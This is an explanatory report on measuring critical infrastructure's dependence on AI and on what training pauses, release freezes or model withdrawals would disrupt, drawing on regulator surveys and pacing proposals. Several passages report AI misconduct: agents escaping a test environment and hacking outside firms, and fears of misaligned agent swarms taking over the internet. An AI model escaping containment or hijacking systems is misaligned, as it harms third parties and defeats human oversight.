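# Measuring how far critical infrastructure depends on AI, and what halting frontier models would disrupt

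## What is measured, and what kinds of halt there are

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly hurt a whole society, such as electricity, water, payments, hospitals, telecommunications and transport. The US Congress, in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, defined it as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety, and many other governments use similar wording. Regulators of banks, power companies and hospitals have begun to ask how much these organisations use AI. They mostly measure adoption, meaning whether an organisation uses AI and how widely. Dependence is about whether a service would fail, slow down or carry on if the AI became unavailable. A bank whose ten thousand employees all draft their emails with a chatbot has high adoption, but it could probably lose the chatbot without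 any disruption to payments.

The difference now matters in practice because people who build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are openly discussing slowing them down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement on the subject (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons for worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI systems have started to help build their successors, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside firms, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company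 to pause training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A common objection to slowing down is that essential services already depend too heavily on AI for anyone to stop it. Whether that is true depends on which AI is stopped, and how.

### Critical operations and office work

An infrastructure organisation's critical operations are the activities whose failure would threaten its survival, its ability to meet its legal duties, or an essential public service. In a grid control room, operators keep generation matched to demand every second of the day. Hospital staff give drugs, read scans and perform surgery, and banks settle payments. These organisations also do a lot of work that is not critical. The grid company writes press releases and plans which trees to cut back along the lines, the hospital sends invoices, and the bank writes marketing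 copy.

The line between critical and non-critical tasks is hard to draw because it depends on how long a task is interrupted. A hospital can send its invoices a week late without patients noticing, but if it cannot bill anyone for three months, it may be unable to pay its nurses. Similarly, if trees near power lines go uncut, they eventually touch the wires. A claim that a task is not critical therefore needs to specify a duration, and a two-day halt tests a different set of activities from a two-year halt.

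### The AI inside these organisations

Much of the AI in critical infrastructure consists of predictive models, which have little to do with chatbots. They take in records and return a score, a forecast or a classification. When a customer taps a card, a predictive model scores the payment for fraud in a fraction of a second. In a grid control room, one forecasts tomorrow's demand from the weather and past consumption. In a hospital, one monitors a patient's temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the risk of sepsis. Models like these are usually small enough to train and run on modest hardware.

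Generative AI produces text, code, images or speech. It includes large language models, which make up most frontier models. In the same three workplaces, a language model can draft the bank's report on a suspicious account, find the right page in the control room's switching procedures, or turn a recorded consultation into notes for the doctor to correct and sign.

Where a model runs also matters. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and customers' software reaches it over a network, so the provider can withdraw it from everyone at once. The bank's drafting tool and the hospital's note-taker are often hosted. The control room's assistant might well run on a machine in the building, because grid operators tend to keep their control systems apart from the internet. Open-weight models make this possible because their developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable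 hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

Systems also differ in who acts on their output. The fraud score typically triggers a refusal without human review. The sepsis score produces an alert, and a nurse decides what to do. An operator may read the demand forecast and then schedule power stations, or scheduling software may use it directly. When advice is lost, the person who was going to decide is still there but is less well informed. Replacing a lost automatic action requires somebody to notice the loss and then somebody to be free to do the job by hand, which for card payments would mean thousands of decisions an hour.

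A halt to frontier models would first affect hosted generative tools, which only advise in these examples. The fraud score, the demand forecast and the sepsis alert would keep working through every halt described below. Real systems don't always divide this clearly. Software sold to a bank as a fraud product may call a hosted language model without the bank knowing. AI agents complicate the division further, because they are generative models that carry out steps in other software instead of handing a draft to a person.

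### Five kinds of halt

"Halting AI" can mean at least five things. In order of how far they reach into the organisations that use AI, they are:

| Kind of halt | What stops on the first day | What carries on | What degrades over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Development of new models | Every released model | Knowledge of recent events; faults that only retraining can fix |
| Freeze on new releases | Launches | Every released model, and development inside the laboratories | The same, while finished successors wait unreleased |
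| Withdrawal of one model | Every tool that calls that model | The provider's other models and everyone else's | Little, once users have tested a replacement |
| Withdrawal of all of one provider's models | Every tool that calls any of them, including tools from other vendors | Rival providers' models; open-weight copies | Rivals' service, if demand outruns their capacity |
| Shutdown of all hosted frontier models | Every tool that calls one | Predictive models; open-weight models on users' own hardware; ordinary software | Local copies, as they age; work that people have taken over, as backlogs grow |

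Staff on a hospital ward would find it hard to tell the first two kinds of halt apart, because neither disrupts anything on the first day. The damage builds slowly as models age. A language model's training data end at some date, so a model that nobody updates has no information about later drug approvals, sanctions lists or market rules. Users can partly make up for this by supplying current documents with each question. Faults are harder to fix without changing the model. If attackers find a way around a model's safeguards, the provider can sometimes block it with a separate filter, but sometimes has to train the model further, which a strict pause would forbid.

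Providers routinely retire older hosted models on dates they announce in advance, and they expect customers to move to newer ones. During a training pause or a release freeze, customers would eventually have no newer model to move to. Providers would have good commercial reasons to postpone retirements, but if they kept to their schedules, customers would lose access to some released models even though the halt was meant to leave those models available.

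A scheduled retirement is also a milder version of the third kind of halt. In both cases the customer's software requests a model by name and the model is no longer available, but a retirement comes with more notice. Switching to another model may take minutes. Checking that the replacement summarises a patient's history as reliably as the old one takes much longer, and a hospital or bank usually has to do this kind of checking before the tool goes back into use.

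Losing a whole provider is more disruptive than losing one model. If a single model is lost, most customers can stay with the same company, under the same contract and security arrangements. If a provider is lost, they need a new contract in the same week as everyone else. A bank may have tested switching to a rival, but only on a normal day, when the rival had spare computing capacity. Nobody can guarantee that capacity when all of a large provider's customers need it at once. The rival's model may also depend on the lost provider, for instance through one of its software vendors.

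In the last case there is no rival provider to switch to. Organisations with their own hardware and an open-weight model could carry on at some loss of quality. Others would have to rely on people, older software or, if the shutdown order exempted them, smaller hosted models. The wording of the order would matter a great deal, because cloud companies also host open-weight models and "frontier" has no fixed lower limit.

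### What the published proposals ask for

Most proposals fall in the first rows of the table or call for less than any row describes. The signatories of the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", which the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They set no date for using those tools. They mention released models only once, when referring to existing work on monitoring releases, and propose nothing that would take a model away from its users. Beyond that, their views differ. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon and urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on development. His colleague Dean Ball says he does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, only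 that there should be a plan for how to do it.

Amodei's September essay calls for pacing, which he writes "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and he proposes three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, setting common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the companies to start on standards voluntarily because laws take time. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) more bluntly called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that safe AI was impossible. The signatories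 of a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) also speak of pacing, and they call on the laboratories to negotiate a framework among themselves that third parties can verify.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a training pause among its tentative proposals for American regulation. This proposal, the simplest of them, would forbid companies to improve their frontier models for a time, including models they use only internally. To enforce this, the government could require companies to spend all their computing power on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Any chips that customers did not need would stand idle. For a hospital or a bank, this would be close to the opposite of a shutdown, because companies that could not use their chips for anything else would have a strong incentive to sell more of the existing service.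 However, the models would stop learning from use, since companies would have to agree not to train on customers' data. A second, looser option would require companies to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that they publish.

The middle rows have fewer advocates. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, thought research itself unlikely to slow but said firms could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be a full or partial freeze on releases. The AI Futures Project paper, which mainly concerns models used inside the laboratories, discusses withdrawing a single model. If a company catches a model doing something plainly against its makers' intentions, the paper says, slowing down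 helps, but it is better to take that model out of use until there is a remedy. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more relevant to the models that outsiders use. In it he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI and proposed mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also argued that government should have authority to intervene in the deployment of systems that pose significant risks, according to Outlook India. Using that authority could produce the third kind of halt even if no one had called for a pause.

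The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back AI development, potentially for decades. The treaty would limit the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would require approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would require neither.

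Released models keep running under this scheme, and according to the abstract, access to "current, safe AI applications" would continue. Data centres could stay privately owned and keep serving existing models while inspectors checked that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. Ordinary predictive models would barely be affected. The lower threshold is about a week of computing on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, and training a model to score fraud or forecast demand normally takes far less computation.

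Frontier models already in service would become outdated, however, because the draft treaty restricts how they could be updated. It counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as "post-training" and caps it at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. An update above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions, and Scher and colleagues name medical technology and self-driving vehicles as candidates. Power grids and banks would have to apply under a catch-all category for other activities that the body's director considers safe.

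Some provisions go further than a training pause. Under Article VII, owners must power off AI hardware if inspectors cannot establish that it is free of prohibited uses. For a customer whose hosted model runs on that hardware, this is a withdrawal. The technical body could also limit the speed of chips or of the connections between them, which might make permitted services slower. Local copies could also be affected, because owners of clusters larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, would have 120 days to bring them into declared and monitored facilities. For smaller installations, this could mean moving the chips to a bigger data centre and using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues do not consider that very onerous, but a grid operator that had bought its own chips to avoid relying on an outside connection might disagree. Countries that stayed out of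 the treaty could fare worse, since the commentary mentions possibly barring them from hosted models altogether. A hospital there would then face something like the fifth kind of halt, while hospitals in member states faced the first.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty at present, but their reasoning about timing is relevant to milder proposals too. Their treaty can leave released models alone because it is meant to halt training before anyone produces a dangerous model. They argue that once a system exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and by more invasive means. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. A training pause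 would not stop models that are already running. If he is even roughly right, a halt that governments agree on in 2027 might have to go further down the table than one they could have agreed on in 2025, and include models that banks, grid operators and hospitals are using by then.

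## From counting AI use to measuring dependence

Most available statistics measure adoption. The US Census Bureau, for example, publishes figures every two weeks on the share of firms that use AI to produce goods or services. In these figures, a brokerage that could not trade without a language model counts the same as one that uses a chatbot to edit its newsletters. Dependence can even fall while adoption rises. If a bank licenses a second language model as a backup for its first, it has adopted more AI, but losing either model would disrupt it less.

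In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board tries to move from counts like these to something closer to dependence. The board brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, but its decisions are not binding on them. South Africa, which then held the G20 presidency, had asked how financial authorities could monitor AI. In early 2025 the board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. It also interviewed authorities with experience of monitoring AI, reviewed published surveys, and met banks, academics and AI companies. The report covers only finance, but a hospital or a grid operator could use most of its terms with little change.

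### What each measure would need as evidence

Suppose a bank uses a hosted language model to repair payment instructions that its automatic checks have rejected, usually because someone typed an address or account number in the wrong place. Six measures could describe this tool, and each needs different evidence.

Measuring adoption requires only a list of the AI a bank uses. The Financial Stability Board recommends inventories that sort uses by financial activity, type of AI and materiality, and calls these direct indicators. Where authorities cannot get them, it suggests proxy indicators, such as AI patents, job advertisements for AI specialists, technology spending, and how often firms mention AI to their investors. The largest American banks have filed more than 1,400 AI patent applications in ten years. This is decent evidence that they do AI research, but it doesn't show how much they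 depend on AI, because a bank may never deploy a system it patents and may rely completely on one it rents.

Materiality is the bank's own rating of how much a use matters to its business. The evidence is the rating and the criteria behind it, because banks may define materiality differently. A bank might rate a model that sets interest rates on personal loans as highly material, since small errors would cost it a lot of money. It might rate the payment-repair tool low because repairing payments earns nothing. Yet if both stopped working, the bank could leave its loan rates unchanged for a few weeks, while rejected payments would pile up from the first morning.

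Criticality is closer to what matters in a halt. The Financial Stability Board counts an AI service as critical if its failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Showing this requires tracing the service to the operation it supports and working out how long that operation could run without it. The definition doesn't specify how long the failure lasts, although whether a service is critical depends on that, as it did with the hospital's invoices. Criticality also changes with volume. Two clerks can repair fifty payments a day by hand but not fifty thousand, and a tool's workload can grow that much without anyone deciding to make the tool critical. The board therefore recommends reassessing criticality periodically.

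Concentration means that many uses, or many institutions, rely on one provider or a handful. A bank knows whom it pays, but that company is often only the last in a chain. The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain of generative AI into five layers:

- hardware, meaning the specialised chips, which is the most concentrated layer
- computing infrastructure, mainly cloud services, where a few global companies dominate
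- training data, much of which is proprietary
- pre-trained models, including the frontier models
- the applications that people use, where concentration varies from one kind of software to another

Two banks may buy payment-repair tools from different software companies that both use the same model. A third bank may use a rival model that runs in the same cloud. Evidence of concentration therefore has to include the supplier at each layer. Which layer matters depends on the type of halt. A developer that withdraws a model removes the fourth layer, while the treaty inspectors described earlier could switch off the first. Some companies now sell both cloud services and models, and a few also make chips, so a customer that loses one of these suppliers may lose several layers at once.

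Substitutability is how quickly the bank could replace the service and how much quality it would lose by doing so. The Financial Stability Board's suggested measures are less helpful here: public rankings of language models, estimates of the time and cost of switching, and the number of competing providers. Rankings can show that good alternatives exist, but not whether a particular one makes more mistakes with this bank's rejected payments or whether its provider would have spare capacity in an emergency. The bank would get better evidence from a timed trial in which it ran real rejected payments through the replacement and counted the errors.

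The last measure is systemic relevance, which asks whether the failure of a provider's critical services could hurt many institutions or the financial system as a whole. According to the Financial Stability Board, this depends on the combination of criticality, concentration and substitutability, and on how quickly the provider could restore the service. If forty banks use the same repair tool, losing it is a nuisance as long as they can all go back to using clerks. If none of them can, payments back up at all forty on the same day, and each bank is also waiting for money from the others. No single bank could predict this from its own records, so an authority would have to compare the answers from all forty.

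### What authorities collect

A large majority of the authorities in the Financial Stability Board's survey collect some data on AI adoption, mostly by sending questionnaires to firms. Most of these exercises are voluntary, so the firms that answer may differ from those that don't. Fewer than half of the authorities collect data every year, and none does so more often, which is slow given how quickly AI use can change. In surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, for example, the share of AI uses in British finance that came from third parties rose from 17 per cent in 2022 to 33 per cent in 2024.

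Less data is available on the questions that bear most directly on dependence. Many authorities ask whether firms use AI from outside suppliers, but only a few ask how material or critical those uses are. Several look at which providers firms use most. The board found little evidence that anyone examines substitutability in depth.

Authorities that do ask about criticality mostly rely on the institutions' own assessments. This is partly sensible, since a bank knows its payment operations better than its supervisor does. But a bank can't see how many of its competitors depend on the same provider, and it may prefer a low rating if a high one brings more paperwork. The Financial Stability Board doubts that surveys are enough for this purpose.

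Such labels can change without explanation. FedScoop reported that US Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers in its AI inventory, from "high-impact" to presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The agency gave no justification and deleted the risk-management answers it had already filled in. The label doesn't measure what would happen if the tool went down, but a bank's self-rated criticality could change in the same way between surveys.

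These gaps weaken the most reassuring finding in the Financial Stability Board's report, that financial institutions seem to be adopting generative AI cautiously and so far make "apparently limited use" of it in critical functions and operations. The board first made this judgement in 2024 and repeated it in October 2025. It may well have been right, but few authorities ask about criticality, and those that do mostly accept the firm's own answer, so the finding is closer to an informed impression than a measurement. It also describes a position that is now at least a year old.

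### Which indicators would help in a halt

The Financial Stability Board proposes dozens of indicators, three of which are most relevant to a halt. One is a register of critical AI services and their providers, which authorities would compile from information supplied by the institutions they supervise. If a provider withdrew its models, a supervisor could use the register to find out which critical services used them and contact those banks first. Some of this information may already exist. Large banks' recovery and resolution plans, which describe how to rescue the bank or wind it down, may list critical AI services. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, also expects banks to map the outside services that their critical operations need.

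Another measure is the number of critical AI services that depend on a single provider or on closely connected providers. This roughly indicates how much damage losing that provider would cause.

The third is the number of systemically important institutions that use third-party AI to support critical operations. An institution is systemically important if its failure could endanger the wider financial system. The board pairs this number with the share of the sector's assets that such users hold. Together, these measures account for size, whereas an ordinary adoption survey may give a small credit union the same weight as a bank that settles payments for half the country.

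These three work best for the loss of a whole provider. If only one model were withdrawn, an authority would need to know which institutions use it. The Financial Stability Board proposes counting the institutions that use each widely used pre-trained model, because it worries that firms with the same model might all buy or sell at the same moment. The count would be just as useful for finding out who is affected when a model is withdrawn.

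If all hosted frontier models were shut down, an authority would want to know how many critical services call a pre-trained model that runs on somebody else's computers. How evenly customers were spread among providers would hardly matter. The board suggests measuring the share of AI applications that use pre-trained models and the share that run off the firm's premises, but for all AI applications rather than critical ones specifically. A training pause would call for different data, on how soon each use suffers if nobody updates the model, and nothing on the board's list covers this.

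The indicators listed under substitutability all either compare one AI service with another or count the AI companies that could supply one. A larger omission is that none of them measures whether people could do the work. A bank with thirty trained clerks and no alternative AI provider would score worse on these indicators than a bank with two providers and no clerks, even though the first bank would be better off if all hosted models were shut down.

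### Two invented banks

An invented example shows why the choice of indicator matters. Bank A and Bank B each report 100 AI systems to their supervisor. At each bank, 40 of these systems run on hosted models and 25 are rated high-materiality. But Bank A has 2 high-materiality systems that run on a hosted model without a tested substitute, while Bank B has 20. The last column shows roughly how widely authorities ask such questions, based on the Financial Stability Board's survey.

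| Indicator | Bank A | Bank B | Do authorities ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems in use | 100 | 100 | Commonly |
| Systems on hosted models | 40 | 40 | Many ask about third-party AI, a broader category |
| High-materiality systems | 25 | 25 | A few |
| High-materiality systems on hosted models | 8 | 22 | A few ask something similar |
| High-materiality systems on the bank's most-used hosted provider | 5 | 20 | A few ask something similar |
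| High-materiality systems on a hosted model without a tested substitute | 2 | 20 | Little sign of it |

The banks are identical on the first three rows, so a supervisor who stopped there would treat them alike. If the supervisor combines two questions and counts the high-materiality systems that run on hosted models, Bank B looks nearly three times as exposed as Bank A. The gap widens to four times when the supervisor counts the systems that rest on the most-used provider. It reaches ten times only when the supervisor asks about tested substitutes.

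The last row can understate dependence because a tested substitute may also be a hosted model. Bank A has tested substitutes for 6 of its 8 hosted high-materiality systems, but if all 6 are hosted, they protect the bank only against losing one provider. If Bank B's substitutes are hosted too, a shutdown of every hosted frontier model would raise Bank A's count from 2 to 8 and Bank B's from 20 to 22. A record of substitutes therefore needs to show where each one runs as well as whether it has been tested.

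The ranking could even reverse. Suppose Bank A's 2 systems screen every outgoing payment against sanctions lists, and the bank will not release a payment it hasn't screened. Bank B's 20 systems price loans, write investment research and choose which customers see which advertisements. All 20 are rated highly because they bring in revenue. After a week without hosted models, Bank A's customers can't pay their rent, while Bank B has lost some income. After a year, Bank B might be in serious trouble too. Materiality ratings would not show these differences, even if both banks had filled them in honestly. A register would show them if it named the operation behind each system and how long that operation could continue without the system.

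### AI that nobody lists, and AI with the wrong label

Both invented banks know which AI they use, but a real bank may not, because its suppliers' software can contain language models that it doesn't know about. For example, an update to a document archive that the bank bought years ago might add a model that the archive's supplier rents from another company. The Financial Stability Board calls such a supplier's supplier an "nth party" and proposes an indicator for this indirect exposure, the share of all third-party business applications that rely on AI. The indicator is sensible but hard to fill in, because authorities generally survey financial institutions and not AI providers, many of which are outside the authorities' reach, and a bank can only report what its software suppliers have told it. The board considers these long supply chains one of the hardest areas to assess.

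Inventories will therefore tend to miss some hosted models, though how many is unknown. The missing ones may be important, since a supplier can put a language model into a payments product as easily as into an archive. An outage would reveal them, as would a contract requiring suppliers to disclose which models they call and to give notice before changing them.

Other systems do appear in the inventories, but firms label them inconsistently. According to the Financial Stability Board, when firms modify a model from an outside provider, some report it as a third-party model and others as internally developed. As a result, two firms with identical systems can report different values for the share of AI that comes from third parties, one of the most common statistics in this field.

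Neither label is much help in planning for a halt. It would be more useful to ask who can switch the system off. If a bank has adjusted an open-weight model and runs it in its own building, the developer can't withdraw it, even if the bank reports it as third-party. Another bank might adjust a hosted model through the provider's website and call the result internally developed, although it would stop working if the provider's service did. Asking whether a system runs on the firm's premises is better than relying on the labels, but still imperfect. A bank can run its own copy of an open-weight model on rented cloud computers, where it would survive the developer's withdrawal but not the loss of the cloud.

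### Maps across sectors

Finance is one of the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal agencies responsible for these sectors to assess the risks of AI in each one, within 90 days and then every year. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments by January 2024, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure. Together, the assessments could have shown where essential services across the country rely on AI.

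The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the assessments against six basic activities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that all 17 identified uses of AI in their sector, and 16 identified ways to reduce risks. None measured how large the risks were, because that requires both the likely harm and its probability, and only one assessment dealt with probability. GAO also found that 7 of the 17 partly matched their remedies to particular risks and the other 10 did not match them at all.

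Even the perfect score for identifying uses is weak evidence, because GAO accepted potential uses as well as actual ones. An agency could pass by listing things that nobody in its sector was doing yet. Most agencies said they lacked data on how their sectors used AI, and they also blamed the 90-day deadline. The template from the Department of Homeland Security left out several steps that GAO later looked for. GAO withheld the names of the sectors behind each finding because the material might be sensitive, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the electricity assessment was better than the one for water.

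The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, then compared the assessments across sectors. They contained more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which the department grouped into ten categories such as forecasting, detecting events and automating customer service. This list shows the kinds of things AI can do for infrastructure, but it doesn't count the power companies that use AI in these ways or the providers they use.

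CISA found that sectors had adopted AI mainly to support functions that were already partly automated, and expected to use it for more complex functions later. Many operators may therefore still have had older software to go back to in early 2024, but they may not have kept it since.

The assessments would have been a poor guide to the effects of a halt even if the agencies had completed every step. CISA's guidance divided AI risks into three categories: attackers using AI against infrastructure, attackers targeting the AI that infrastructure uses, and failures in how an AI system is designed or installed. None of these covers a provider switching off a working model for safety reasons. One assessment came close to covering it by recommending backup systems and a kill switch for any AI that had been compromised. An operator who could safely use that switch could probably also cope if the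 provider shut the model off.

Agencies were due to submit a second round of assessments by the end of January 2025, but President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January. The department had agreed to the recommendation to improve its guidance, but GAO still lists it as open. The department explained that the government had paused the underlying infrastructure policy for review. As of February 2026, the department expected to finish the guidance by 31 March 2027.

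More recent American initiatives have focused on attacks. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate AI as a separate critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of protecting models and data centres. The group bases its argument partly on dependence. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, it describes AI as already interwoven with other critical sectors, so that a single attack could spread across several industries. Designation would give AI companies access to federal help but would not by itself produce a list of the hospitals and utilities that rely on them.

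The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group, might be able to compile one. It covered twelve sectors in November 2026, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, and its aims include better understanding critical dependencies. However, the guidance it issued that month was about preparing for an AI-driven increase in cyber threats.

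European rules will produce some of the missing information, though not in one place. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must state on a standard form how hard the provider would be to replace and whether they have an exit plan. This is nearly the information needed to assess the effects of a halt, but the form has no category for AI, so a supervisor would have to identify the AI services by other means. Outside finance, the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Once those rules apply, suppliers will have to register such systems at national level. A hosted assistant that finds pages in an engineer's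 manual would probably not count as a safety component, however much the engineers relied on it. In Britain, the Financial Stability Board considers the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority surveys among the richest public sources on reliance on outside AI providers, but they cover only financial firms.

The strongest claims about dependence are hard to check without a map across sectors. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, says that critical infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations. It argues that operators should add safeguards now, before it becomes too difficult and expensive to reverse course. It contrasts a bank, where a faulty model might send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where the failure of an AI-enabled control system might cut off the supply.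 Both examples would more typically involve predictive models or specialised control software than a hosted frontier model. The paper could therefore be right that infrastructure increasingly relies on AI in general, and a halt to frontier models might still leave both systems running. A useful map would have to record the type of AI as well as its importance.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A utility that planned to use a hosted model while restoring power after a blackout would have to make sure the blackout had not also cut off the data centre or the network connection to it.

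## Finance: what regulators' surveys show

Finance has more detailed figures on AI than most critical sectors, and many of them come from one British survey. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on 26 October 2026, is the fourth in a series that began in 2019. The two regulators come closer to measuring dependence than most, because they ask firms how important their AI systems are, who supplies them, and how hard the suppliers would be to replace.

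### Who answered, and what changed since 2022

Banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies submitted 196 responses. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 105 of these firms completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents. Taking part was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA regulates roughly 40,000 firms, so those that answered may be unusually interested in AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

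According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, the top ten respondents account for 43 per cent of all reported AI systems and 62 per cent of those that firms rated highly material. Percentages of systems therefore largely reflect a few large firms. They are probably a better guide to the effects of a halt than percentages of firms, since most people's salaries and card payments pass through a few large banks.

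The table below compares the main results with those of earlier rounds, including the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

| What firms reported | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems from third parties | – | 35% | 53% |
| Foundation-model uses (2024) or generative AI systems (2026) | – | 17% | 56% |
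| Top three model providers' share of relationships | – | 44% | 54% |
| Top three cloud providers' share of relationships | – | 73% | 79% |

The numbers all rise, but the regulators warned, according to DIGIT, that differences in respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons between years. The fourth row also mixes two measures. In 2024 firms counted "use cases" of foundation models (large general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks), and in 2026 they counted generative AI systems. A bank with one writing assistant that its staff use for twelve purposes could report one system or twelve use cases.

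The increase from 35 to 53 per cent in the third row is the most relevant to dependence, because it suggests that firms now rent much of the AI they consider most important. Changes in the questionnaire are unlikely to explain all of such a large rise. But ten firms hold 62 per cent of these systems, so a single big bank could change the figure a lot by joining the survey, leaving it or rating its systems differently.

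### Which work uses frontier models

Although 56 per cent of AI systems are generative, firms may have added them alongside the older kind rather than replacing it. Suppose a bank had 100 AI systems in 2024, 17 of them generative. If it has since added 89 generative systems and switched nothing off, 56 per cent of its systems are now generative, and all 83 of its older models are still running.

Those older models probably still do most of the work that must happen within seconds, such as scoring card payments for fraud, because a large language model would usually be too slow and expensive. Lenders have another reason to keep predictive models for credit decisions. They must be able to explain why they turned an applicant down, and a refusal is easier to trace to particular facts with a conventional credit score. In automated trading, the need for speed also favours small models and ordinary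 software, although a trading firm may well use a language model to summarise the news.

Generative AI is more common in work with text and code. According to DIGIT, firms have deployed agents most widely for coding and office productivity. Agents are less common in customer service. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 16 per cent use them for automated communication with customers, and 34 per cent either do so or plan to. Operations and IT account for about 31 per cent of all reported AI systems, more than any other area.

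National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes a firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of customers, who found it clearer. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes another firm that keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable, which its chatbot uses to flag people who may need help from a human adviser. If the complaints tool stopped working, staff could send less polished letters. Losing the chatbot would be more disruptive, because everyone it had been serving would call the same advisers at once.

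Losing coding tools would affect banks differently, because payment software written with an AI agent keeps running without it. The loss would slow the writing of new software and the repair of faults. A bank might barely notice on a quiet day, but the loss could do serious harm if a payment system failed during the halt and the engineers were used to relying on an agent to locate faults.

A survey that counts AI systems doesn't measure how often losing one would matter. The generative AI it counts can also include models other than frontier ones, since a bank would report a small open-weight model that it runs on its own machines to sort incoming letters.

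### Who supplies the models

Third parties supply 39 per cent of the reported systems and 53 per cent of the high-materiality ones. Neither figure measures how much high-materiality work relies on a hosted frontier model. Many third-party systems are fraud or credit products that contain only predictive models and may run in the bank's own data centre. Both figures may also leave out tools that banks built on hosted models and labelled as internal. Third-party systems and generative systems surely overlap, probably a lot, but the published shares don't prove it, since 39 per cent (third-party) and 56 per cent (generative) add up to less than 100. A regulator would have to cross-tabulate the answers to the two questions to measure the overlap.

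The ten large firms make this harder to interpret because they hold 62 per cent of the high-materiality systems. If all the smaller firms' high-materiality systems come from third parties, only about 24 per cent of the large firms' do. If the smaller firms build all of theirs themselves, about 85 per cent of the large firms' systems come from third parties. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but a halt that reached third-party models would have very different effects at the two ends of that range.

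The survey's figures on model providers relate more directly to frontier models. Firms reported their relationships with providers of model APIs, which let a customer's software call a hosted model, and the three largest providers have 54 per cent of these relationships. For cloud and computing, the three largest have 79 per cent. Each link between a firm and a provider counts as one relationship, so a firm with four providers contributes four, and a provider used to draft a bank's newsletters may count as much as one used to check its payments.

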